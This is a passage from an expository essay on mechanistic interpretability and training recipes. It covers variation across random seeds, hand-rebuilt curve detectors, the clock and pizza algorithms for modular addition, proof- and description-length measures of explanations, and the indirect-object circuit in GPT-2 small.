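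The visual area V1 illustrates both kinds of factor. The formula for Gabor filters lets a person work out, without running the model, that removing the filters for one orientation will make edges at that orientation harder to detect, but it doesn't explain why V1 has such filters. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images accurately while using as little activation as possible, and it developed filters resembling Gabor filters. This suggests that V1 has such filters because they represent natural images efficiently. Deep networks trained to recognise objects predict V1 better than either model, so Cao and Yamins explain V1 by what later areas need from it. They admit that this explanation is harder to reason with than the formula.

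They compare training to evolution. The architecture corresponds to anatomy, the loss to a goal related to survival, and the learning rule to evolution and learning within a lifetime. In both cases, the constraints explain the result only if they leave few alternatives. Cao and Yamins distinguish four possibilities:

| Case | Possible solutions | Solutions found in nature | Should a trained model resemble the brain? |
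|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One | One | Yes |
| Convergent | All similar | In several distant lineages | Yes |
| Contingent | Several different ones | Only one, by accident of history | No |
| Multiple | Several different ones | Several | No |

A biologist who finds a single solution in nature can't tell from this alone whether it was the only possible one or an accident. Cao and Yamins think object recognition is highly constrained, because engineers tried many designs that failed before finding networks that predict the activity of neurons in the monkey's brain without being trained on neural data. They think this would be close to a miracle if the similarity were only superficial. Their argument assumes that such predictions are hard to get right. Untrained and shallower networks did worse, which supports the assumption, but a model could still predict the activity from texture or background,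 as the critics in the last section pointed out.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins generalise this into the contravariance principle, which says that the harder a task is, the smaller its set of solutions. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The networks that solve A are then a subset of those that solve B, so there can't be more of them. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that this makes the principle a tautology.

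The small networks from the first section are an example. Let B be the original task, with inputs of 0 or 1. Both the network with h1 and h2 and the rival with g1 and g2 solve it. Let A be the same task with one more requirement, that the output be 1 when both inputs are 0.7. The original network still succeeds, as the first section showed. The rival fails A because it subtracts one input from the other and gets 0, so neither g1 nor g2 comes on and the output is 0.

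However, a smaller set of solutions can be just as varied. Suppose a network can solve an easy task with some weight set anywhere from 0 to 10, but can solve a harder one only with that weight from 0 to 1 or from 9 to 10. The harder task has fewer solutions, but two of them can still differ by as much as 10. Anyone who concludes that a network and a brain are alike because both solve a hard task is assuming that the task's solutions resemble each other, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

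The definition also covers fewer cases than the word "harder" suggests. Cao and Yamins contrast sorting photographs into 1,000 categories with telling apart two simple shapes on a grey background. The first task is harder in the ordinary sense, but a network that solves it has no output for the two shapes, so strictly speaking it doesn't solve the second.

Cao and Yamins offer the principle as a heuristic. Based on it, they advise modellers to train on realistic, difficult tasks from the start, because many unrelated mechanisms can solve a simplified one. The success of the fly experiments, which used narrow behaviours, is compatible with this advice. A narrow behaviour makes it easier to find the parts responsible within one brain, while a hard task makes it more likely that a separately trained model will have similar parts.

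### Running the recipe again

A training recipe is runnable, but it produces a network rather than a behaviour. Someone who retrains with new seeds gets a family of networks, which they can run on new inputs. To reproduce the particular network they wanted to explain, they would have to repeat every random choice exactly, and they would end up with the same unreadable weights. Retraining with new seeds does, however, show which properties the recipe determines.

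In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, 100 separate times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each time starting from the same pretrained copy. The network had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the examples. On new pairs of the same kind, every run had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of sentence pairs on average.

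The researchers then used pairs designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 runs, averaging 19%, where guessing would give 50%. With passive sentences, no run scored above 4%. So the recipe explains the overall accuracy and the failure on passives, but not how well a particular network distinguishes a subject from an object.

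These networks also seem to differ internally. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful ones used syntax, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. Later researchers found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, so the direct path from one group's weights to the other's passes through weights that perform worse.

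D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a recipe underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new data of the training kind. Such networks may still behave differently on other data. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seed. They also took one pretrained copy of BiT, a larger network, and trained it further 30 times with different seeds and three ways of setting the new starting weights. Average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, was:

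| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted which runs would be most accurate on distorted ones.

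McCoy and colleagues had suspected that results would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned 20 networks from each copy. On a sentence-similarity test, they measured how closely each network's associations between gender and occupation followed the real proportion of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 networks and had little to do with their accuracy. On a related test with pronouns, networks from the same pretraining run tended to give similar results. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that such a result describes one trained network, and that claims about an architecture or learning rule require results from several seeds.

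### Whether larger models converge

These experiments are several years old, and their networks are small by current standards. Their evidence on how size affects variation between runs is mixed. BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. The comparison also understates BiT's variation, because all 30 runs shared the same pretraining. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated how much accuracy would vary between runs on an unlimited supply of test examples. The larger model varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.08 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the base version.

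In more recent work, by contrast, Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different seeds, sizes and architectures often represent their inputs in similar ways, and that the similarity grows as models get larger and perform better. Image generators with different architectures can even produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This convergence is roughly what Cao and Yamins would expect if better performance leaves fewer possible solutions. But Simon and colleagues add that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and they list its extent as an open question.

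Both sets of findings could be correct. The 100 BERT runs agreed on most ordinary sentence pairs but differed sharply on sentences with the subject and object swapped. A measure that averages over many inputs could therefore make two networks look alike even if they handle one kind of sentence differently. A network can score 84% on MNLI without relying much on word order. If the runs differ because MNLI is too easy in this way, training on more pairs where word order matters should make them more alike. McCoy and colleagues suggest broader training data as one remedy, along with architectures that favour particular solutions.

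### What a theory of training could supply

Simon and colleagues argue that researchers are beginning to develop a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, of how training recipes produce networks. The theory mostly concerns how aggregate quantities, such as the loss, change during training.

The curvature of the loss is one example. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w and equals λw²/2, where λ is the curvature. The slope is λw, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with (1 − ηλ)w. The steps settle towards the minimum only if λ is below 2/η. Above that value, w overshoots by more each time. A real network has a far more complicated loss, but when researchers train one on all its data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises until it is close to 2/η and then stays there. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would stay near 20. This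 is a precise prediction about training, but it doesn't describe what any unit in the network does.

Simon and colleagues expect the theory to help people who study internal mechanisms test their assumptions, for instance that a network represents each feature as a direction across many units, or that a few components carry out each task. A theory could establish when training produces networks like this. The theory should also help explain how mechanisms form, which researchers already study for induction heads, the lookup components from the first section.

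They don't expect the theory to identify what a feature means. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of internal mechanisms to biology, and they consider the physics "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". They also expect a theory that covers large language models to take considerable time. In the meantime, they think theorists should try to explain mechanisms that others have found by examining trained networks.

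## Two small mechanisms rewritten by hand

You can test an explanation of a trained network by using it to rebuild the mechanism. As with the microprocessor's adder, copying the mechanism part by part would not show any understanding. But if someone builds a working copy from a short description, without consulting the original's weights, that is evidence that the description contains what matters. Researchers have run tests of this kind on two small mechanisms, one that detects curves in photographs and one that adds numbers.

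### Curve detectors from a short program

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divides reverse-engineering it into two steps. The first is to find out what each unit responds to, and the second is to understand the weights between units. They have to come in this order because a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.3 between two units without knowing that, say, one detects horizontal lines and the other detects arches.

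Ten units in the network's fifth convolutional layer respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. Researchers disagreed about whether units like these track properties that people can name. *Curve Detectors* recommends curves as a test case because they are only slightly more complex than the Gabor filters that everyone accepts, and because artificial curves are easy to generate. An experimenter can rotate one and plot how strongly each unit responds at each angle.

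In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out how the network builds these units. As Rabiza recounts, they sorted the units in the first five layers into families and traced the weights from the curve detectors back to the pixels. Gabor filters combine into rough lines, which combine into cleaner lines and early curves, which then combine into curves. The weights follow a simple rule in which a curve unit has positive weights from the line units that lie along the curve.

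A simplified unit shows why the rule works. Suppose it takes input from three places in a row. It adds 1 for a rising line on the left, 1 for a flat line in the middle and 1 for a falling line on the right. It subtracts 1 for a falling line on the left and 1 for a rising line on the right. An arch then scores 3, a straight horizontal line scores 1, and a cup, which falls, flattens out and rises, scores −1. With a threshold of 2.5, only the arch turns the unit on. Rotating the whole pattern of weights by 90 degrees produces a detector for a curve that opens sideways.

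Rotation also cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. The real circuit has around 50,000 weights, but most of its families contain copies of roughly the same unit at different angles, so a reader who understands one copy understands the others.

To check their understanding, the team wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a blank network. Olah calls the result a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of units over five layers. The team then showed synthetic curves to both networks. Cammarata and colleagues report that the hand-made curve units approximated the natural ones across a range of sizes and orientations. Rabiza concludes that the description accurately reflects how the circuit is organised.

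This is good evidence about how the circuit handles the shape of a curve, but it is little evidence about how it handles other properties of an image. The natural units respond to a curve whatever its colour or texture, but the hand-made ones lacked this robustness. The description must therefore leave out part of the mechanism, and the team could discover this because they could run the description. We also can't infer from the match on synthetic curves how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if the hand-made units replaced its own.

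Olah mentions another test, editing the original network. When the team removed a unit that detects heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Removing a unit ties it to behaviour more directly than the rebuilding does, but it doesn't test an account of how the network constructs the unit. In 2020 the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, and Olah stated in his slides that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network completely.

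### Ten units, many features or one

The ten curve units leave gaps between the orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) looked for curve detectors in these gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features detected curves at the missing orientations.

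*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) objects that the autoencoder still uses a separate feature for each range of orientations. The paper's method groups features into blocks, and one block stayed active for curves at every orientation. Each curve's orientation is represented by a position on a circle within that block.

So the same layer has at least three descriptions. One has ten detectors, another has a larger set of narrower detectors, and the third has a single variable for the angle of the curve. The third is the shortest, and it explains why so many of the units look like rotated copies of each other. But the program that filled in the weights had to specify individual units, because weights connect units.

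The sequence from lines to curves may not depend on the architecture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines networks that process images without InceptionV1's layers of filters. It describes a circuit in which line detectors combine to form a curve detector, which then combines with more line detectors to form a more complex one.

### Addition on a circle

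The second mechanism performs modular addition, a task that people already understand completely. In modular addition, we add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. When p = 7, adding 3 and 5 gives 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. A twelve-hour clock works the same way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this with p = 113. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models. It has attention heads, which copy information between positions in the input in proportions that depend on the input, and ordinary layers of units. This one had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer almost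 all the others correctly.

The researchers claim that the network places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. Let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how far around the circle each step from one number to the next goes. The network carries out these steps for each of a few frequencies:

- It represents a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
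- It computes cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
- It computes sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
- It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

The network then adds the scores from its different frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total. The last step in the list is linear, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each answer and the output weights can contain them.

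For p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. Their sum is 411.4 degrees, which is 51.4 degrees past a full turn, the position of 1. The table gives the score of every answer at k = 1, at k = 2, and with both added together.

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
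| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the second widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra lead matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 1, the two answers next to the right one score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and its two neighbours about −2.

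### Replacing the network with the formula

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the formula in the weights. The 113-by-512 matrix that turns the units' activations into scores is almost entirely made of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting these patterns left a remainder less than 0.55% of the matrix's original size. Measured along the ten matching directions, the units' activations closely approximated cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance.

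Most individual units were also simple. For 433 of the 512, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for over 85% of the variance in the unit's activation.

They then changed the network and measured its loss, which here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73.

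| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the units' activations that match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. These ablations are much more informative than the lesions of the microprocessor, because the researchers could use their hypothesis to predict which changes would be harmful.

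In several of these tests the network did better with the formula than without it, so the formula can't be an exact description of the network. A fit of the five cosines to the network's scores accounted for 95% of their variance, and the other 5% made the answers slightly less certain. It is reasonable to treat this remainder as noise when explaining how the network adds, but an explanation of which pairs get the least confident answers would have to include it.

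The formula also helped to explain how the network learned. After fitting its training pairs, the network kept failing on new pairs until around 10,000 passes through the data, then quickly learned to answer them. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss at earlier stages of training using only the five frequencies. This loss began to fall between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary loss on new pairs was still flat. The circuit had formed gradually, and the sudden improvement came when weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers.

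Other networks learn the same method. Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results when they changed the number of layers, the amount of data or p. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the method in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another. Altering that network's weights confirmed that the frequencies contribute to its accuracy. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks.

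### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in a transformer's design can change the method it learns. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention, so it always combined the two inputs in the same proportions.

Both models place the numbers on circles. Model B then uses the method that Nanda and colleagues described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. This method requires multiplication, because the formula for cos(w(a+b)) contains products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Model B's attention can multiply because its proportions depend on the input, but Model A's attention can't.

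Model A uses a method that they call the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. Each line, with the space around it, makes a pair of opposite slices. The score of an answer is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

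The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The second is the clock's score. The next table gives the scores of the right answer and its nearest wrong answers for four pairs that add up to 1 when p = 7, using only k = 1.

| Pair | Clock: right answer, rivals | Pizza: right answer, rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00, 0.62 | 1.00, 0.62 |
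| 0 and 1 | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.56 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.39 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.22, 0.14 |

Both methods give the right answer for every pair, but in the pizza method the right answer's lead nearly disappears for 2 and 6, which are almost opposite on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the pizza method can't distinguish them even though their sums differ.

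Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify each model's method. They kept only one circle in the representation of the inputs. Model A then got 32.8% of pairs right overall and none at certain distances between the inputs, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%. Using several circles corrects errors because a pair that is opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

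They also compared the two formulas with all of Model A's scores, one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%, even though Model A doesn't use the clock. A researcher who had tried only the clock could have taken 75% for partial success and blamed the rest on noise. Removing frequencies one by one, as Nanda and colleagues did, wouldn't have helped either, because the pizza and the clock both depend on a few frequencies.

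Models A and B give the same answers by different means, like the small networks with h1 and h2 and with g1 and g2 in the first section. They also illustrate how weakly a task can determine the method a network learns. Zhong and colleagues kept the training pairs the same and varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, and the learned method switched sharply between the two. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others used methods that involved no circles.

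### Opening the last layer

The pizza formula leaves out how a layer gets from the midpoint to the score when its units can only add and replace negative sums with 0. The angle of the midpoint is w(a+b)/2, so the layer has to double that angle without multiplying.

Chun Hei Yip and colleagues opened this layer in 2024 and interpreted its units as carrying out numerical integration, in which one approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. The idea is easiest to follow if each unit has its own preferred direction φ. The unit's input is largest when the midpoint lies in that direction, and the unit raises the score of answer c in proportion to cos(wc − 2φ). Write ReLU(z) for the function that returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and θ for the angle of the midpoint. Adding up many such units, with directions spread evenly around the circle, approximates the integral

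∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2θ − wc)

Since 2θ is w(a+b), the right-hand side is the clock's score times a constant. The unit's input also grows with the midpoint's distance from the centre, which gives the pizza its extra factor. This account explains how the pizza doubles the angle, rather than just stating that it does. A reader can also use it to predict that removing one unit would remove one rectangle, making the total less accurate mainly for midpoints within 90 degrees of that unit's direction.

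### One algorithm or two

Whereas Yip and colleagues added detail, others have used more abstract descriptions to find out what the networks share. Fourier transforms, the mathematics behind the sines and cosines, suit modular addition but not every task that combines two things into a third. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) therefore generalised the account to other operations, such as reordering a list twice in succession. In this version, the network represents each input by a matrix and combines two inputs by multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, each matrix is a rotation, so the clock is a special case.

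McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm at a higher level of abstraction. They call it an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, a number from 0 to 14 can be recovered from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, only 8 has the remainders 2 and 3. A prime number such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar but approximate way. In the first table for p = 7, the frequency k = 1 favours the answers 0, 1 and 2, and k = 2 favours 1, 4 and 5, so 1 is the only answer favoured by both.

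This account unifies results that had seemed to conflict. Zhong and colleagues had found two methods, and other studies had reported that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer. McCracken and colleagues treat these as different ways of combining rough clues. They also say that the units in a network using the pizza method look identical to simpler ones once the inputs are renumbered.

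Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on which details matter for the question being asked. The abstract account is enough to explain why a network that learns this task uses several frequencies and doesn't need all of them. Predicting which pairs a network will get wrong after damage leaves it with one circle requires the finer description, even if the abstract one fits both, because the clock and the pizza get different pairs wrong.

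An abstract description is also more general partly because it claims less. If it applied to every network that solves the task, we would learn nothing new about a particular network by finding that it applied there. McCracken and colleagues' description does rule out some possible networks, such as those that store the answers in a table or use only one frequency.

### A better explanation as a shorter proof

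In all these cases, people judged each explanation by several kinds of evidence. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes a more objective measure, which is how much an explanation shortens a proof that the network performs well.

The proof has to establish a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs". Running the network on every input and counting the correct answers proves the best possible bound, but that proof is as long as the complete table of answers. A proof with no computation establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. An explanation should allow a short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy.

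Suppose a network has twenty on/off inputs, and all the weights from the inputs are equal. The output can then depend only on how many inputs are on. That number is between 0 and 20, so 21 calculations are enough to prove what the network does on all 1,048,576 combinations of inputs.

Gross and colleagues studied one-layer, attention-only transformers that output the largest number in a list. Such a network can do this by attending much more to larger numbers and then copying whatever it attends to. Suppose a list has four numbers from 0 to 9, and attention grows tenfold with each step up in value. One calculation shows that in all 2,916 lists with exactly one 9, the 9 gets at least 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 77%, of the attention.

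To complete the proof, we must show that 77% is enough for the network to answer 9. We don't know what the other numbers are, so we have to assume that the remaining 23% favours a wrong answer as strongly as possible. If 9 still wins, we have proved that the network is right on all 2,916 lists. If it doesn't, the proof can't count any of them as correct, even if the network gets every one right. A shorter proof treats more cases together and has to make more worst-case assumptions, so its bound on accuracy is usually lower.

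Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding of their networks. More understanding led to shorter proofs, which they call preliminary evidence for their approach. They also found they could use the tightness of the bound to grade an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the network computes. If an explanation is wrong about some part of the network, a proof based on it must allow for large errors there, which lowers the bound.

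The measure improves on comparing outputs because every step of a proof has to hold for the network's actual weights, so nobody could use it to attribute g1 and g2 to the network that contains h1 and h2. But it also penalises explanations for something that may not be a flaw in them. Describing the main pattern in a set of weights leaves small differences that follow no pattern, and a proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst possible way. With 100 differences of size 0.01, the worst case is a total error of 1. If their signs are random, a typical error is only about 0.1. These errors also grow as they pass from one step of the calculation to the next. Gross and colleagues call them "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle.

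They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which would give up the certainty of a proof but fit better with how Nanda and colleagues treated the last 5% of the variance. The study has other limits. The networks were tiny, the part of the proof about how attention copies numbers to the output stayed long, and writing the proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

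### Counting the bits

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure explanations by their length and by the length of the corrections they need. They borrow this from the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models of data. Applied to a network, it says:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections that turn the explanation into an exact account of the network

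The first term is the explanation's complexity. The second measures its faithfulness, since a more faithful explanation needs fewer corrections. For the small network from the first section, "OR" is a very short explanation but needs the correction "except when both inputs are on", while "OR but not AND" is slightly longer and needs none. That network has only four input combinations, so naming an exception takes 2 bits. With twenty on/off inputs, naming one takes 20 bits, so listing 1,000 exceptions separately takes 20,000 bits.

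The two formulas for Model A are a more realistic example. The pizza formula has one more factor than the clock formula, but on the first circle it leaves 0.8% of the variance in the scores unexplained, compared with 24.6% for the clock. If we treat the remaining errors as independent and normally distributed, correcting the clock's scores to a given precision takes about 2.5 more bits per score than correcting the pizza's. Model A has 59 × 59 × 59, or 205,379, scores, so the pizza formula saves about half a million bits, far more than are needed to describe the extra factor.

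Gauderis and colleagues ask a user to choose how much error is acceptable, then look for the least complex explanation within that limit, rather than simply minimising the total. This is close to Cao and Yamins's preference for the least detailed description that still predicts the behaviour, except that complexity and error are both measured numerically.

A short explanation that gives the correct answers may still not describe how the network computes them. The shortest description of what the network of Nanda and colleagues does is "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113". It gives almost every answer correctly, while a table of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits. But it doesn't mention circles or frequencies, and it would describe a pocket calculator doing the same calculation equally well. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require an explanation to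 be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the network computes, within the chosen error. This requirement rules out the one-line description, as well as calling a part "a mathematical function", which is true of every part.

Complexity is harder to measure than faithfulness because it depends on who is reading. "Rotate by the sum of the angles" is a short explanation unless the reader has to learn trigonometry first. To avoid asking people, Gauderis and colleagues rearrange the network into simpler parts that compute the same thing, then measure the complexity of the resulting structure. They derive conditions under which a simpler structure guarantees a more concise explanation. Testing whether people find the more concise explanation easier to use would still require giving readers both versions and asking them to predict what the network will do.

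## A partial circuit in GPT-2, tested by swapping activations

Nanda and colleagues trained their network only on modular addition, so nearly everything in it served that task. A language model uses the same parts for many tasks, so to explain how it does one of them, we first have to find the parts involved. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attempted this in GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards.

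Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should continue with "Mary". A person can solve the task by picking the name that appears only once. They generated the sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names.

GPT-2 gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. This measure ignores every word except the two names. Researchers who still use the task sometimes report lower figures; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small.

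### What each group of heads does

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. At every word the network keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. A head working at one word compares a "query" from that word with "keys" from the words up to that point, and copies information from the words that match best. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups:

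- Two previous token heads work at "went", the word after the first "John". They record there that the preceding word was "John".
- Three duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
- Four induction heads also work at the second "John". They use the record at "went" to find the place just after the first "John", and so supply much the same information.
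- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the final "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the information about the repetition, and use it to change the queries of the name mover heads.
- Three name mover heads also work at "to". Because of the changed queries they attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the score of whatever name they attend to.
- Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.
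- Eight backup name mover heads mostly matter when the ordinary name movers are missing.

The researchers found these groups by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output along a single route, such as the route to the final scores, with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route carried something the task needed. They then looked for the heads that feed into that head, and so on back to the words.

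They also checked that the name mover heads copy names by calculating what each would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads unexpectedly took over. Removing a part can therefore have almost no effect even when the network normally relies mostly on that part. The team suspects that these backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

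### Three scores for a circuit

To measure how well the circuit performs, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 with every head outside the circuit held at an average value. They took the averages from sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Averages from the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name appears twice, which is part of what the circuit has to detect.

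The first criterion, faithfulness, compares the circuit's logit difference with the whole model's. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be missing parts. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either one is enough, a circuit with only one copy would score perfectly on faithfulness. The second criterion, completeness, therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when an experimenter removes the same heads from both. In this example, removing the copy that the circuit includes would disable the circuit but not the model.

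There are too many sets of heads to test them all. The circuit and the model stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that produced a gap between the two of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

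The last criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. Every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some contributed little more.

Faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete. The team also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, which made it more faithful than the full circuit, but removing heads at random was enough to show that it was incomplete.

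### Running only inside the original

This circuit runs only inside GPT-2, with the remaining heads frozen. That is a significant limitation compared with the hand-written curve detectors of the last section, which ran in a blank network.

The frozen heads still supply information. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template, so the averages include whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. The circuit accounts for which name GPT-2 predicts, given that it will predict one. To run the circuit on a sentence that fits none of the templates, someone must first decide which sentences to average over.

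The researchers left the other parts of GPT-2 intact as well, including the feedforward layers between the attention layers. Removing all of these feedforward layers except the first makes the model unable to do the task, but the explanation doesn't cover what they contribute.

So the circuit is a partial explanation in Cao and Yamins's terms. It reproduces the behaviour on new names, but it relies on parts of the model that nobody has explained. Later researchers built replacement models, which substitute more readable components for some of those parts.

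The short rule behind the circuit can be run without GPT-2. It lists the names, crosses out any that appear twice, and gives the one that remains. The rule fails when an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", mentions Mary a second time, because it then crosses out both names. GPT-2 still ranks "Mary" higher in most such cases, with an error rate of 23.4%, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeats the subject's name instead.

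Wang and colleagues thought of this test because their circuit depends on detecting repetition, and the rise in errors supports their account. But neither the rule nor their analysis predicts the 23.4%, and they acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Swapping one intermediate value

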